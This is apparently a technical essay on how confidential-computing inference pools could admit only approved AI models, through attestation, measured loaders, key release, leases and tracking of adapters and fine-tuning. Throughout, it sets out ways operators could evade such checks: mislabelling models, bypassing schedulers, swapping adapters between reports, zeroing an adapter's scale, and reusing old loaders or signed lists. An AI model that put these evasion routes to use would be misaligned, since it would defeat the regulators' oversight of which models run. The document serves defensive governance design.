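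For each proposal, Bicakci's proposed system would produce a signed record linking the hash of the original submission, the hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read, a measurement of the model and rubric, and the output. He cautions that this record would not show that the score was fair. He also reports that Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure has a public policy identifying the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt.

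An approving body would have to decide how much of this its approval covers. If it tested a model with a particular safety prompt, the prompt belongs in the measurement. If it judged the weights safe under any prompt, measuring the prompt only adds reference values to maintain.

The serving program has to be measured in either case, because it decides which weights to load. Dm-verity guarantees the contents of one disk, but it can't prevent a program from ignoring that disk and downloading another model over the internet. The program could also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Tinfoil, for example, lets customers who run their own software attach an encrypted, writable disk, and leaves its contents out of the attestation because they are data, not code. Weights are also data, so the disk could hold an unapproved model unless the customer's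 software prevents it.

Even a measured serving program can behave differently depending on how someone starts it. On Linux, for example, an environment variable (a setting that a program receives from its surroundings) can make it load an extra code library. According to Gloria Z, Trail of Bits treated incomplete measurement as a major source of vulnerabilities in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. She thinks such omissions may be the most likely way for a scheme to fail, because an attacker can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. One remedy is Tinfoil's measured configuration file, which is enforced by the first program to run inside the VM.

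### Four private-inference services

Apple, Google, WhatsApp's owner Meta and Tinfoil all run services of this general kind to convince users that the company can't read their requests. A user who wants privacy mainly needs to know what the software does with data, and the identity of the weights is secondary. This probably explains why the designs differ so much in how they identify the weights, which matters most for an approved list.

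| Service | What the attestation covers | Are the weights included? | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | All code on the server | Apple protects them against alteration; unclear whether outsiders can identify them | Measurements of all code in each release |
| Google Private AI Compute | Software in protected environments using Google's own AI chips | Unclear | Unclear |
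| WhatsApp Private Processing | The confidential VM's software, with gaps that the audit criticized | Unclear | Measurements of accepted software, in a third party's ledger |
| Tinfoil | Firmware, kernel and configuration file | Yes, through the root hash | Expected measurements for each release, which depend on the root hash |

Apple's approach is the closest to Tinfoil's. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of its system, states that all code and model assets have the same integrity protection, which Apple adapted from the protection on Mac system disks. Apple also promises to publish the measurements of all code in a log that nobody can edit without detection. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. But the promise about the log mentions only code, not weights, so it doesn't establish that an outsider could look up which model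 a release contains.

Tinfoil logs the measurement it expects from each release. That measurement depends on the configuration file, which contains the root hash, so the company can't switch models without a new log entry. Tinfoil's *Simple Attestation Architecture* describes the weights as pinned to the log for this reason. The server that directs requests to the models also publishes a list of the machines it currently uses, with the expected measurement of each. These are Tinfoil's descriptions of its own product, but anyone can inspect the code and repeat the calculation for a published model.

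With a log of this kind, a company can still change its model, but it has to do so in public, and somebody has to read the log and object.

The larger companies have given outsiders less to inspect. As of late 2025, Google had released a summary of an outside audit but no source code. WhatsApp's auditors rated the lack of reproducible builds as high severity, which meant that nobody outside Meta could compile the source code and get exactly the program that Meta runs. Meta has since made partial progress on this.

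Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart the software on Apple's devices for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* and found that Apple's builds aren't reproducible either. Each request carries a token to prove that the device may use the service, and Apple's published code checks the token's signature. The researchers overwrote the signature with zeros and the server answered anyway. Apple may have switched the check off with a setting, or the running program may differ from the published code. Because the builds aren't reproducible, nobody outside Apple can find out which by compiling the code and comparing hashes. The fault affected access to the service rather than the model, but a check on weights could be missing in the same way.

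Dittmar and colleagues also wanted to know whether Apple had changed its model. They had no direct access to it, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers researchers demonstration models to run on their own computers. So they concluded from the live model's responses that it had stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January. If the log had contained a root hash for the weights, they could have compared two entries to find out.

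In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine Intel TDX, Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. This is closer than anything in the other three designs to the machine count that a coverage claim needs. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

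### Large models and the cost of confidential GPUs

The 140 GB model needs at least two H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each, and more in practice because the GPUs also have to store the conversations in progress. Early confidential set-ups attached only one GPU to each VM, so they couldn't have run this model at 16 bits.

That limit no longer seems to hold. Tinfoil's start-up program checks every GPU attached to a VM, which suggests a VM can have more than one, and Apple says its Google servers handle its most demanding tasks. If a model is split across eight GPUs, a verifier should require a valid report from each, since one GPU outside confidential mode could expose its share of the weights. Data passing between the GPUs also needs protection.

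Some AI chips can't attest to their own state. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic describes two ways to bring an AI chip into a protected environment. The chip can have the necessary features built in, as the H100 does, or engineers can build a bridge to it from the protected environment on the main processor. Bridging might let a pool include older chips, but a chip with no identity of its own can't sign a report, so the verifier would have to rely on the software that controls the chip.

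The runtime overhead is harder to estimate. Tinfoil's figure of 80% applies to reading the disk and excludes any slowdown from the GPU's confidential mode. That slowdown comes largely from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, so it should affect many short requests more than long computations that stay inside the GPU. Gloria Z expects some "privacy premium" because engineers have optimized most serving programs for speed rather than verification. She also notes that researchers have tried some of the proposed verification methods only on small models and still need to test them on frontier models. A provider deciding whether to put thousands of GPUs into a pool would need measurements from its own models and traffic.

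The main cryptographic alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights or relying on the chip's manufacturer, but it is far slower. Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude, and Bicakci considers such proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters, including the 140 GB example.

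## How does a pool refuse a model that is not approved?

Once a measurement covers the weights, a verifier can tell which model a server has loaded. To refuse a model, some component also has to act on that information. The component could be the scheduler that assigns work to servers, the program that loads the weights, or the service that hands out decryption keys.

Suppose model M is on the approved list and its developer distributes the weights only in encrypted form. Model U is not on the list, and anyone can download its weights.

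| Enforcement point | M on a pool server | M on a server outside the pool | U on a pool server | U on a server outside the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Allows it | Blocks it, unless the provider bypasses the scheduler | Blocks it, if the customer labels it truthfully | Blocks it, if the label is true and the provider uses the scheduler |
| Measured loader | Loads it | No check, because the loader isn't there | Refuses it | No check |
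| Key release | Hands over the key | Withholds the key, so nobody can read the weights | No effect, because U needs no key | No effect |

### Scheduling only onto attested servers

The OpenStack filter accepted any unmarked workload. A pool that restricts models has to reverse this default, so the scheduler refuses any job that doesn't name an approved model. The customer would submit a job with the model's name and the hash of the software image that will run it. The scheduler would look up both, then choose a server with a recent, valid attestation.

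Nvidia's reference architecture for confidential inference includes part of this check. One version runs on Kubernetes, widely used software that distributes programs across servers. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* says a job must request the confidential runtime, a GPU, a suitable server and an approved image. If any of these is missing, the system should refuse the job and tell the operator which one. This checks the software image, but not whether the model is on a list of approved models.

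If the scheduler is the only check, an honest customer gets a server for the approved model M and none for the unapproved model U. A dishonest customer could label U as M, or submit a harmless program that downloads U an hour later. The scheduler wouldn't detect either, because it never reads the weights.

It also checks a host only when placing a workload there, as the OpenStack filter did. *OSSN-0059*, an OpenStack security note by Xin, describes how an attacker could exploit this by starting a protected virtual machine on a trusted host, stopping it, compromising the host and then restarting the virtual machine.

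A second check at that point might not have helped. Chivers believed that the host would still count as trusted until it rebooted (*Trusted vm can be powered on untrusted host*, 2015).

### A provider that ignores the verdict

The scheduler belongs to the provider, so a provider that wants to host U can start it without using the scheduler. Nicolae Paladi raised this problem on the OpenStack mailing list, and Tian (2012) replied to him in *Plans for Trusted Computing in OpenStack*. Paladi pointed out that a dishonest provider could ignore a failed attestation, launch the virtual machine anyway and hand it to the customer. Donald Dugger, another participant, had answered that the design assumed customers trusted the provider, even if an intruder had compromised some of its servers.

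Paladi proposed a test that the customer could carry out:

1. The customer encrypts a secret so that only an attestation service can read it, and sends it along with the request for a virtual machine. An outside body runs this service.
2. The service checks the chosen host. If the host passes, the service encrypts the secret again so that the host's TPM will reveal it only in the approved configuration.
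3. The host recovers the secret and puts it into the new virtual machine.
4. The customer looks for the secret inside the machine.

The provider could still launch the machine on an unattested host, but the secret would be missing and the customer would know.

Dugger thought an outside body would add a lot of complexity and expose the provider's infrastructure. Tian doubted that an outsider who hadn't built the software could tell whether it was safe. Every provider combined different components, versions and patches, Rackspace claimed it could publish a new build in under an hour, and a malicious provider could hide a security hole anywhere in the software. Paladi replied that someone had to define a trustworthy configuration no matter who did the checking. He suggested that a provider could keep separate hosts, with their own update process, for customers with special requirements.

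Confidential VMs have since reduced Tian's problem, because the customer no longer has to trust the provider's hypervisor. An outside body can concentrate on the firmware and one VM image, but it still has to judge that image, and the image's hash doesn't help with that.

Paladi's test also relies on a customer who wants to catch the provider. A customer who is paying to run U has no reason to complain that the secret is missing. A restriction on models needs a check that works even when the customer and the provider cooperate to evade it.

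### A loader that checks the approved list

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a program that could be adapted to refuse unapproved models. The paper explains how to run a model on someone else's servers without revealing the weights or the users' data. The program, called a loader, is the core of this system and runs inside an isolated environment such as a confidential VM. It decrypts the weights and the user's input, runs the model and returns the output, and it must not use the weights or input for anything else.

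The loader contains no secrets, because anyone who obtained its image could extract them. The same loader can load many different models and should rarely need changes, so an approving body can examine one program thoroughly instead of a new one for each model.

The paper's loader protects whichever model it receives and has no approved list. To enforce one, it would need these extra steps:

1. The loader obtains the approved list and checks the approving body's signature, using a public key built into its own measured image.
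2. It copies the weights into protected memory and hashes them there.
3. If the hash is on the list, the loader adds it to a measurement register and sends the weights to the GPU.
4. If the hash isn't on the list, the loader erases the weights and stops.

The loader accepts model M because its hash is on the approved list, and refuses model U because its hash is not. Renaming U as M makes no difference because the loader ignores the name. The loader would also refuse a version of M that someone had fine-tuned for a harmless purpose, unless the list could identify approved models by signer or by property instead of by hash.

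If the list is a separate signed file, the approving body can add models without changing the loader's measurement. The file would be small, since a list of 500 models takes up 16 KB at 32 bytes per hash. The loader can also add the file's hash to the register to show which list it used.

Keeping the list in a separate file lets the host cheat by supplying an old one. If the approving body removed a model in May, the host could give the loader April's list, which has a valid signature and still includes the model. The loader can't always keep a record of the newest list it has seen, because some VM-based environments have no private storage that survives a restart. The loader could instead send the approving body a nonce and accept only a list signed together with that nonce. The approving body would then have to run a server that is available whenever a model starts.

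### Releasing a key only to attested servers

The loader's check depends on the loader being there. Key release protects M even on servers where it isn't. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes it roughly like this:

1. M's developer builds and signs a VM image, encrypts the weights, and gives a key-management service the key and the conditions for releasing it.
2. The operator of the servers starts the image with the approved GPUs attached.
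3. The VM sends a verifier attestation evidence from the processor, the GPU and the VM itself.
4. The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features and GPUs in an unapproved state.
5. A key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, and sends the key to the VM through a secure channel.
6. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

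The messages in step 5 pass through the host, which must not be able to read the model key. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the isolated environment therefore creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The service encrypts the model key with that public key, so only the environment that produced the attestation can recover the model key. The service doesn't need to handle the 140 GB of weights, which can stay encrypted in ordinary cloud storage.

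The verifier may need help judging some of the evidence. In the Kubernetes version described in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, it can pass evidence from specialized hardware to services run by Nvidia or Intel. A separate service supplies the known-good measurements, and someone has to register the hash of each VM image there before the image can receive a real key.

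If a provider copies M's encrypted files to a server outside the pool, that server can't produce acceptable evidence and never gets the key. The provider gains nothing by ignoring the verdict, because the model it launches would still be encrypted. The workload can't run without this key, whereas Paladi's secret only revealed that a host was unattested.

Key release restricts M to approved servers, but it doesn't stop any server from running an unapproved model such as U. U's weights are already readable, so any server with enough memory can load them without contacting a key broker. Even a server that has just received M's key could run U on another GPU.

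A loader could be written to accept only weights whose keys come from the approving body. The unapproved model U would then fail to load, even though its weights are public, because the approving body had never encrypted a copy. But only the loader would be blocking U, so the provider could still run it on any server without that loader.

### Leaving no other path to the GPU

To claim that it excludes an unapproved model U, a pool needs a loader that refuses U and is the only program that can send work to the GPUs. Running a model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, so any customer who can run their own code on a GPU can write a few hundred lines that load U without the loader.

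A shell would be just as bad, because it lets someone type commands on a running machine. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a build of the company's architecture with the security firm Fortanix, in which the confidential VM has a minimal set of programs and no remote login. The Kubernetes version comes with a test that tries to run a command inside the protected job, attach a debugger to it and copy its memory. Each attempt should fail or go through an emergency procedure that exposes neither the model nor its key.

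An approving body would need to confirm that the measured image has these protections. It would also have to look for less obvious ways to load an unapproved model, such as a serving program that installs extensions or fetches other weights on request.

The loader must also control all eight GPUs on server 12 from the earlier example. The Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists two supported modes for H100s, one that gives all of a server's GPUs to a single VM and one that gives each VM a single GPU. The first mode suits an exclusion claim better because one loader covers the whole server. In the second, the verifier needs valid evidence from eight VMs and a way to confirm that the server has no ninth GPU.

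Nvidia doesn't support servers that have some GPUs in confidential mode and others outside it, but an operator who wanted to run U might not care about support.

Even with all eight GPUs covered, the claim holds only while the VM is running. In the Fortanix build, the host has no Nvidia driver, so it has no ordinary way to use the GPUs. But the operator controls the host, so it could shut down the VM, install a driver and then run U on the same chips.

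NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* accepts that an operator can switch off a server or refuse to launch a VM, and treats this as an availability problem. That makes sense when the goal is to protect M, because M stays encrypted when the VM stops. But a regulator has to consider that the server could be running something else during any interruption.

The verifier can reduce this risk by asking for fresh evidence often. Operators of the Fortanix build already monitor regular attestation signals, which Nvidia calls heartbeats, to check whether the service is healthy. A regulator could use similar signals to enforce its list. If a server that attests every ten minutes stops for three hours, the verifier can measure the gap but can't tell whether the server broke down or was running U. Chips that themselves refused unapproved work would remove this ambiguity, but they belong to a different kind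 of proposal.

### Managed services and rented servers

How much of this is practical depends on what the provider sells. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two kinds of service. In inference-as-a-service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, the provider runs the models and customers send requests. In infrastructure-as-a-service, the provider rents out virtual machines, AI chips and storage, and customers build their own services on them.

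A managed inference service could support an exclusion claim. The provider chooses the software on every server, and customers send only text, images and other data for the model to process, so they don't need a shell or their own GPU code. The provider could put the same measured loader on every server in the pool and let an approving body examine it. This would mainly inconvenience the provider's engineers, who would lose some of their usual debugging tools.

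Unapproved models are much harder to exclude from rented servers. The customer pays for full control, which includes installing new serving software, training models or using the GPUs for other work such as weather simulation. If the customer uses a confidential VM, the hardware will attest to the customer's image. That image probably contains a general-purpose operating system that can run any model, so the attestation would show that the pool can't claim to exclude unapproved models from that server.

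A provider could require every VM with a GPU to start from the approved loader, but it would then in effect be selling a managed service. A compromise is to let customers run their own code on ordinary servers without AI chips and have that code send requests to the loader over the network. This would work for many applications, such as chatbots and coding tools, whose developers need a model's answers but not access to the GPU, though not for customers who train models or write their own GPU code. Small models can run on ordinary processors, so a strict pool would have to restrict the ordinary servers too.

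### Who holds the keys and who sets the reference values

Both designs divide control among parties that don't trust each other. Nvidia's version for confidential VMs divides it like this:

| Party | What it controls | What others trust it to do | What it must not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, VM image and conditions for releasing the key | Define the approved software | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
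| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, networks and launching VMs | Keep the service available and launch VMs correctly | Readable weights, model keys or the VM's memory |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, the verifier's policy and the key service | Enforce the policy and keep records | Control of the host or VMs, by default |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation and measurement tools | Make them work correctly and fix flaws | Live model keys, unless it runs the key service |
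| Business using the model | Its users and data policy | Decide what data may enter | Readable weights or model keys |

The model provider decides which measurements to approve, and the key-release authority holds them as reference values and applies them. In the OpenStack pool, the cloud provider did both jobs.

The table has no approving body. If U's developer encrypted U, built an image for it and set its own conditions, this architecture would host U as securely as it hosts M. Nvidia also says the design doesn't protect against a malicious image from the model provider. To exclude U, a regulator would have to take over some of the model provider's role by approving images itself, and it would need the key-release authority or the loader to enforce its decision.

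Pattern Labs and Anthropic pay more attention to where the key service runs, because whoever controls it may be able to read the weights. They compare three places:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient. But an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights, and the cloud provider could bypass the policy too.
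- A machine belonging to the developer removes those risks. The developer then has to secure the connection to it, protect the keys and write software that checks attestations correctly, which is difficult.
- A key service inside the isolated environment keeps the key there from its creation. This is hard to build where the environment has no permanent private storage, but the paper concludes that models needing protection from state-sponsored thieves effectively require it.

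For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights.

These choices protect M's developer, but the developer could still release the key to a server that a regulator hadn't approved. If the regulator wanted a veto, the developer and the regulator could each hold part of the key, so that neither could release it alone. Neither design splits the key this way, and doing so would not affect U.

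The two designs also differ on who may read the code. Nvidia expects the parties usually won't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can agree instead on signed files, measured builds and release conditions. It reserves source review and outside audits for more demanding cases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party that relies on the isolated program to be able to audit its source and confirm that the finished program matches that source. If one party builds the program alone, the others can't be sure that party hasn't added a way to leak their data.

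A claim that the pool excludes a model needs this stricter approach. A hash can show that server 12 runs the same loader as the rest of the pool, but only someone who has studied the loader can tell whether it refuses U. With reproducible builds, the approving body could confirm that the source code it studied produces the measured hash. Without them, it could use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or rely on an outside group that had done so.

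Much of the key-release machinery is available now. Nvidia declared its open-source Kubernetes version ready for production in May 2026, while Red Hat offered confidential GPU support in its version only as a preview. A pool would still need the approved list and a loader that enforces it.

### Keeping the list current and withdrawing a model

Whoever imposes the restriction would normally sign the list. A provider enforcing its own rules can use its own key, but a regulator that distrusts the provider can't leave the signing to it. The regulator also has to control the loader's reference values, because a provider that could choose them could approve a loader that ignores the list.

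Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit a key service's policy can in effect decrypt the model. Similarly, anyone who can sign the list can admit any model to the pool. The approving body could publish every version of the list and require two officials to sign each change, so that a stolen key or a corrupt employee would be easier to spot.

When a developer releases a new version of M, NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires someone to register the new file's details, update the key policy and retire the old keys. Updates to firmware, drivers or the VM image need new reference values before servers can receive real keys. If the approving body is slow, providers must choose between delaying a security fix and losing access to the models.

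To withdraw M, the approving body signs a new list without it, and the key-release authority stops releasing M's key. After that, a server should be unable to start M. In Nvidia's test of this case, once the model provider disables a key, decryption must fail during start-up, and the service must not run on access it was given earlier.

Changing the list or the key policy doesn't interrupt servers that are already running M, because they have the key and the decrypted weights are in GPU memory. The approving body can order the provider to shut those servers down, but that relies on the provider's cooperation. It could instead have the loader treat each approval as a lease that the loader must renew.

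Suppose leases last an hour and server 12 renews its lease at 12:00. If the approving body withdraws M at 12:05, the server keeps serving M for 55 minutes, then the loader stops answering requests. With a 24-hour lease, it would continue for almost a day. Renewing 1,000 servers every hour takes only about 17 renewal requests per minute, but an hour-long failure of the approving body's service could stop every model in the pool, including the approved ones. The loader also needs a clock that the host can't set back.

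An approving body might therefore use long leases for most models and short ones for models it may need to stop quickly. In either case, withdrawing a model can shut down a business that depends on it. For an emergency stop, Nvidia expects a record of who disabled key release, why, what this affected and how someone can approve a restart. A regulator would probably also need an appeals process.

If M's developer had published the weights, there would be no key to withhold. The pool's loaders would still refuse M once they had the new list, but servers outside the pool could continue to run it.

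The approving body may also have to withdraw approval from a loader that turns out to have a security flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone starts an old version of an isolated program that has a known flaw, passes attestation because the key service still accepts that version's measurement, and uses the flaw to get at the weights. An attacker could use an old loader in the same way to get U past the loader's check. Nvidia's instructions call for keeping the earlier reference values when an image changes, so that an operator can return to the previous version. This could allow the attack if the verifier continued to accept those values. It is safer to keep the old values only as a record and to approve one again only if that version has no known security flaw.

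## What happens to the measured state when weights are modified after launch?

The loader's check and the launch measurement both describe the weights at a single moment, but models keep changing as developers publish new checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), customers fine-tune models on their own data, and engineers convert them to save memory. A pool may then reject a harmless new version because its hash isn't on the approved list, or miss a harmful change because nothing measures the weights again.

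A pool can miss a change to the weights because the launch measurement doesn't change when memory does. Suppose a server starts at noon with the approved model M, and at 3 p.m. a program inside the VM overwrites half of M's weights in memory. An attestation at 4 p.m. will have a fresh signature but the same launch measurement as one from 12:05 p.m. The hash tree on M's disk doesn't reveal the change either, because the kernel uses the tree only when it reads from the disk.

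The table below assumes a fairly strong set-up. M's weights are on a disk whose root hash is part of the launch measurement, and a measured loader hashes every weight file it loads and adds the hash to a register.

| Change | Launch measurement | Loader's register | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint loaded at a restart | Changes | Changes | Any verifier, at the next attestation |
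| Adapter loaded at start-up | Changes only if the measured configuration includes the adapter's hash | Changes | A verifier that checks the register |
| Adapter swapped while the model is serving | Stays the same | Changes at each swap | A verifier that asks for a new report and reads the log |
| Training that updates the weights in memory | Stays the same | Stays the same, unless a program hashes the weights again | Nobody outside the VM |
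| Quantized or merged copy loaded at a restart | Changes | Changes | Any verifier, but the hash doesn't show which model the copy came from |
| Quantization or merging in memory | Stays the same | Stays the same | Someone who has studied the software and its settings |
| Different prompt or retrieved document | Stays the same, unless the configuration includes the text | Stays the same | Users, if the answers change |

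Without the measured loader, a swapped adapter would be as hard to detect from outside as training in memory.

### A new checkpoint at a restart

Suppose M's developer trains it for another week and publishes the result as M2. To serve M2, the operator has to build a new disk image and restart the VM, which changes the launch measurement. The verifier then fails the server until someone adds M2's reference values, so the operator can't introduce a new checkpoint unnoticed by this route. But until those values are added, the verifier rejects M2 just as it would the unapproved model U, even if M2 differs from M by one small correction.

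In a pool that accepts signed models, by contrast, the loader admits M2 as soon as the developer signs it. The launch measurement stays the same, so the verifier may not detect the change.

### Adapters loaded at start-up

An adapter is easier to overlook because it is small and leaves the base model's files untouched. A widely used kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers h by a large table of weights W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction calculated from two much smaller tables, L and R:

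output = Wh + s × L(Rh)

The scale s sets the strength of the correction, and the rank is the shorter dimension of L and R. At rank 16, an adapter for a table with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs needs 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, compared with 67 million in the table itself.

Suppose the 140 GB model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and the adapter changes two tables in each layer, the query and value projections. The query projection is the table just described. The value projection has only 1,024 outputs, so its part of the adapter needs 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 147,456 numbers. The two parts total 409,600 numbers per layer, or about 33 million for the whole model. At two bytes each, the adapter takes up 66 MB, about 0.05% of the base model's size. A verifier that checks only the base model's hash will get the approved value with or without the adapter.

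In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service that also covers the adapter. They put a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and a rank-16 adapter in a confidential VM on real TDX hardware. The adapter's owner sends the VM the adapter's decryption key only after checking the VM's attestation. The VM then decrypts the adapter and compares it with the approved identity. Once the model is ready, the service refuses any second key that would replace it.

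Turning the adapter on changed the output in all 144 comparisons with the base model. When Li and colleagues loaded the adapter but set its scale to zero, all 144 outputs matched the base model's. A correct hash for the adapter file therefore doesn't prove that the adapter affects the output. If an approving body accepted a model only with a safety adapter, an operator who controlled the scale could disable the adapter without changing the model file or the adapter file. A scale above the tested one might also cause problems, though the experiment didn't cover this. The measurement should include the scale, or the measured software should hold it constant, as it does in this service.

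The experiment also shows the effect of changing a file after it is checked but before it is used. Li and colleagues replaced the base model's weights just after the loader had verified them. All 180 outputs changed when the serving software reopened the file by name, but none changed when it used the bytes that the loader had already checked. In a separate test with the files in a read-only image, both methods gave the same outputs, and all 24 attempts to write to the files failed.

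This is good evidence for one fixed adapter on an ordinary processor, but it doesn't cover GPUs or servers that switch between adapters. The cloud platform also reported that its security components were out of date, so the researchers had to relax their attestation policy to run the experiment.

### Swapping adapters while the model is serving

A provider can save a lot of memory by keeping one copy of a base model and many customers' adapters on the same machine. Li and colleagues mention two systems, S-LoRA and Punica, that process requests for different adapters together on shared GPUs. At 66 MB per adapter, about 150 fit in 10 GB of spare GPU memory and about 15,000 fit in a terabyte of main memory, though a provider might host far fewer to keep the service fast. Even then, two requests that arrive in the same second may use different adapters, and the launch measurement can't reflect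 either one.

The loader's register can change after launch. Suppose the loader uses the toy hash function from the start-up example, which joins the register's old value to the new two-digit hash, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The base model M has the hash 31, adapter B has 58 and adapter C has 76. The loader starts with an empty register and records each item before using it.

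| Event | Joined number | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load M | 0031 | 31 |
| Load B | 3158 | 54 |
| Replace B with C | 5476 | 44 |

Removing B from memory doesn't undo its effect on the register. A second server that loaded M and then C, without using B, would have a register value of 72 (the remainder of 3176). Both servers are now running M with C, but their registers differ. If the first server switches back to B, its register moves to 93 instead of returning to 54.

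A verifier therefore can't keep one reference value for "M with C". It can't list every possible history either, since with 1,000 adapters there are a billion possible sequences of just three loads. Sokolov's verifier accepted only one register value, so it would have flagged an approved adapter as a mismatch too.

The verifier needs the event log, a list of the hashes in the order the loader recorded them. It replays the log, calculating 31, 54 and 44, and compares the final result with the value in the signed report. If they match, it looks up M, B and C on the approved list. The operator can store the log on an ordinary disk because the replay would reveal tampering. For example, deleting B would give 72 instead of 44.

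Replaying the log only works if the loader records enough. Suppose it drops B and goes back to serving plain M. If it doesn't record the removal, the register stays at 54 and the verifier can't tell whether B is still active. If it records removals too, the verifier can tell which adapters the server had loaded, but not which one answered a particular customer. For that, the loader would have to sign a record for each answer and include the adapter's hash in it.

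Only a restart clears the register, except for a few TPM registers meant for debugging and applications, which software can reset at any time and the loader shouldn't use. If the loader only recorded adapters and never refused any, an operator could load a forbidden adapter just after one report, restart the VM before the next, and present a clean register. The verifier would see that the VM had restarted but not why. Collecting reports more often shortens the time available for this, but a loader that checks the approved list before every load prevents it.

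Such a loader can also keep the log short. Logging one swap per second would add 86,400 entries a day. The loader could instead record the hash of the approved list once and then swap among the adapters on it without logging each swap. The verifier would no longer know which adapters the server had used, but an exclusion claim only requires that all of them were approved.

### Training that changes the weights in place

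Training is the hardest case because the weights change at every step. Full fine-tuning can alter any of the 70 billion weights in memory without writing to the disk or changing the launch measurement or the loader's register. The same VM could then answer requests with the new weights. Nobody could have put the new weights' hash on the approved list beforehand, because the weights weren't known before training.

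Hashing the weights during training at least leaves a trail. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed a system called AFTUNE for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model that they aren't allowed to see. It works like this:

1. The provider publishes the hash of the base model.
2. During training, the provider saves the weights at regular intervals, along with some intermediate results, and sends the customer their hashes.
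3. After training, the customer picks some parts of the run at random. A protected environment on the main processor repeats those parts from the saved data and compares the results with the provider's.

The provider must commit to the hashes before it knows which parts the customer will check. If it tampers with 100 parts out of 1,000 and the customer checks 10, the customer has about a 65% chance of catching the tampering.

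For language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, AFTUNE increased training time by 11% to 36%, depending mainly on how often the provider recorded hashes. Storage may be a bigger obstacle, because the provider had to keep 131 to 304 GB of data for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a run of 100,000 examples would need at least 6.4 TB.

Comparing hashes also doesn't work for the repeated calculation, because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently and the smallest difference changes the hash. Jin and colleagues instead accept results that are close enough. This worked for training in a common 16-bit number format. But when they checked a finished model's calculations in the same format, the errors were so large that an attacker could hide changes among them. Using 32-bit numbers made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

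AFTUNE was built to show a customer that the provider trained the model as agreed. A pool meant to keep out unapproved models could use a simpler rule. It could leave training code out of the approved serving image, run training on separate servers, and treat the resulting model as a new one that needs approval before the loader will accept it. An approving body would have to check that the serving image has no way to write to the weights. Under this rule, a provider couldn't keep updating a model while it served customers.

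### Quantizing and merging

Quantizing or merging a model either produces a new file or changes the weights in memory. Merging permanently adds an adapter's correction to the base weights, leaving one ordinary model. Merging adapter B into M rewrites the query and value tables in all 80 layers, about 6 billion of the 70 billion weights. If the operator saves the merged model and loads it at a restart, the root hash changes as completely as if someone had replaced M with U.

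The person who makes the new file can hash the model before and after the conversion, which adds little time. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) quantized Llama-3.1-8B in a confidential VM with an H100, which took 774 seconds without measurement and 813 seconds with it. A signed report containing both hashes could serve as a lineage record, a statement of which model the new one came from and how. Without such a record, the verifier can't tell from the two hashes that the models are related.

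When weights are converted in memory, the loader records the hashes of the approved files, but the GPU runs different weights. This can happen when the serving program quantizes the weights during loading or merges an adapter into them. The dLoRA system decides while it is running whether to merge an adapter or keep it separate, so the weights in GPU memory may change several times an hour without anyone having done anything wrong.

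Rounding can make this worse. Suppose a program keeps three significant digits, a base weight is 0.997 and the adapter adds 0.006. The sum, 1.003, is rounded to 1.00. When the program later subtracts 0.006 to remove the adapter, it gets 0.994 instead of 0.997. A hash of the weights in memory would then not match M, even though the operator believed it was serving the original model. The program can avoid this by keeping a clean copy of the affected weights or reloading them from disk.

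### Prompts and retrieved documents

Many applications look up documents and insert them into the prompt, so someone can change a chatbot's answers by editing a web page, and measuring the weights will not reveal it. In the study by Li and colleagues, the base model got 14% of 400 conversations exactly right when its prompt included three worked examples, compared with 62% for the model with the adapter. The adapter mattered much more in this case, but this was one narrow task and one very small model, and larger models are often better at learning from examples in a prompt.

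An approving body could measure a fixed system prompt, but it could hardly approve every document and user message in advance. Its approval would therefore have to allow a range of prompts or come with separate rules about how people use the model.

### How long would the approved list be?

If each version needs its own hash, the length of the list depends heavily on how the pool handles adapters. Suppose a base model comes in three file formats and customers have made 1,000 adapters for it.

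| What the pool allows | Hashes on the list |
|---|---|
| Adapters in separate files, which work with all three formats | 3 + 1,000 = 1,003 |
| Each adapter merged into each format | 3 + 3 × 1,000 = 3,003 |
| The same, plus every pair of adapters merged into each format | 3,003 + 3 × 499,500 = 1,501,503 |

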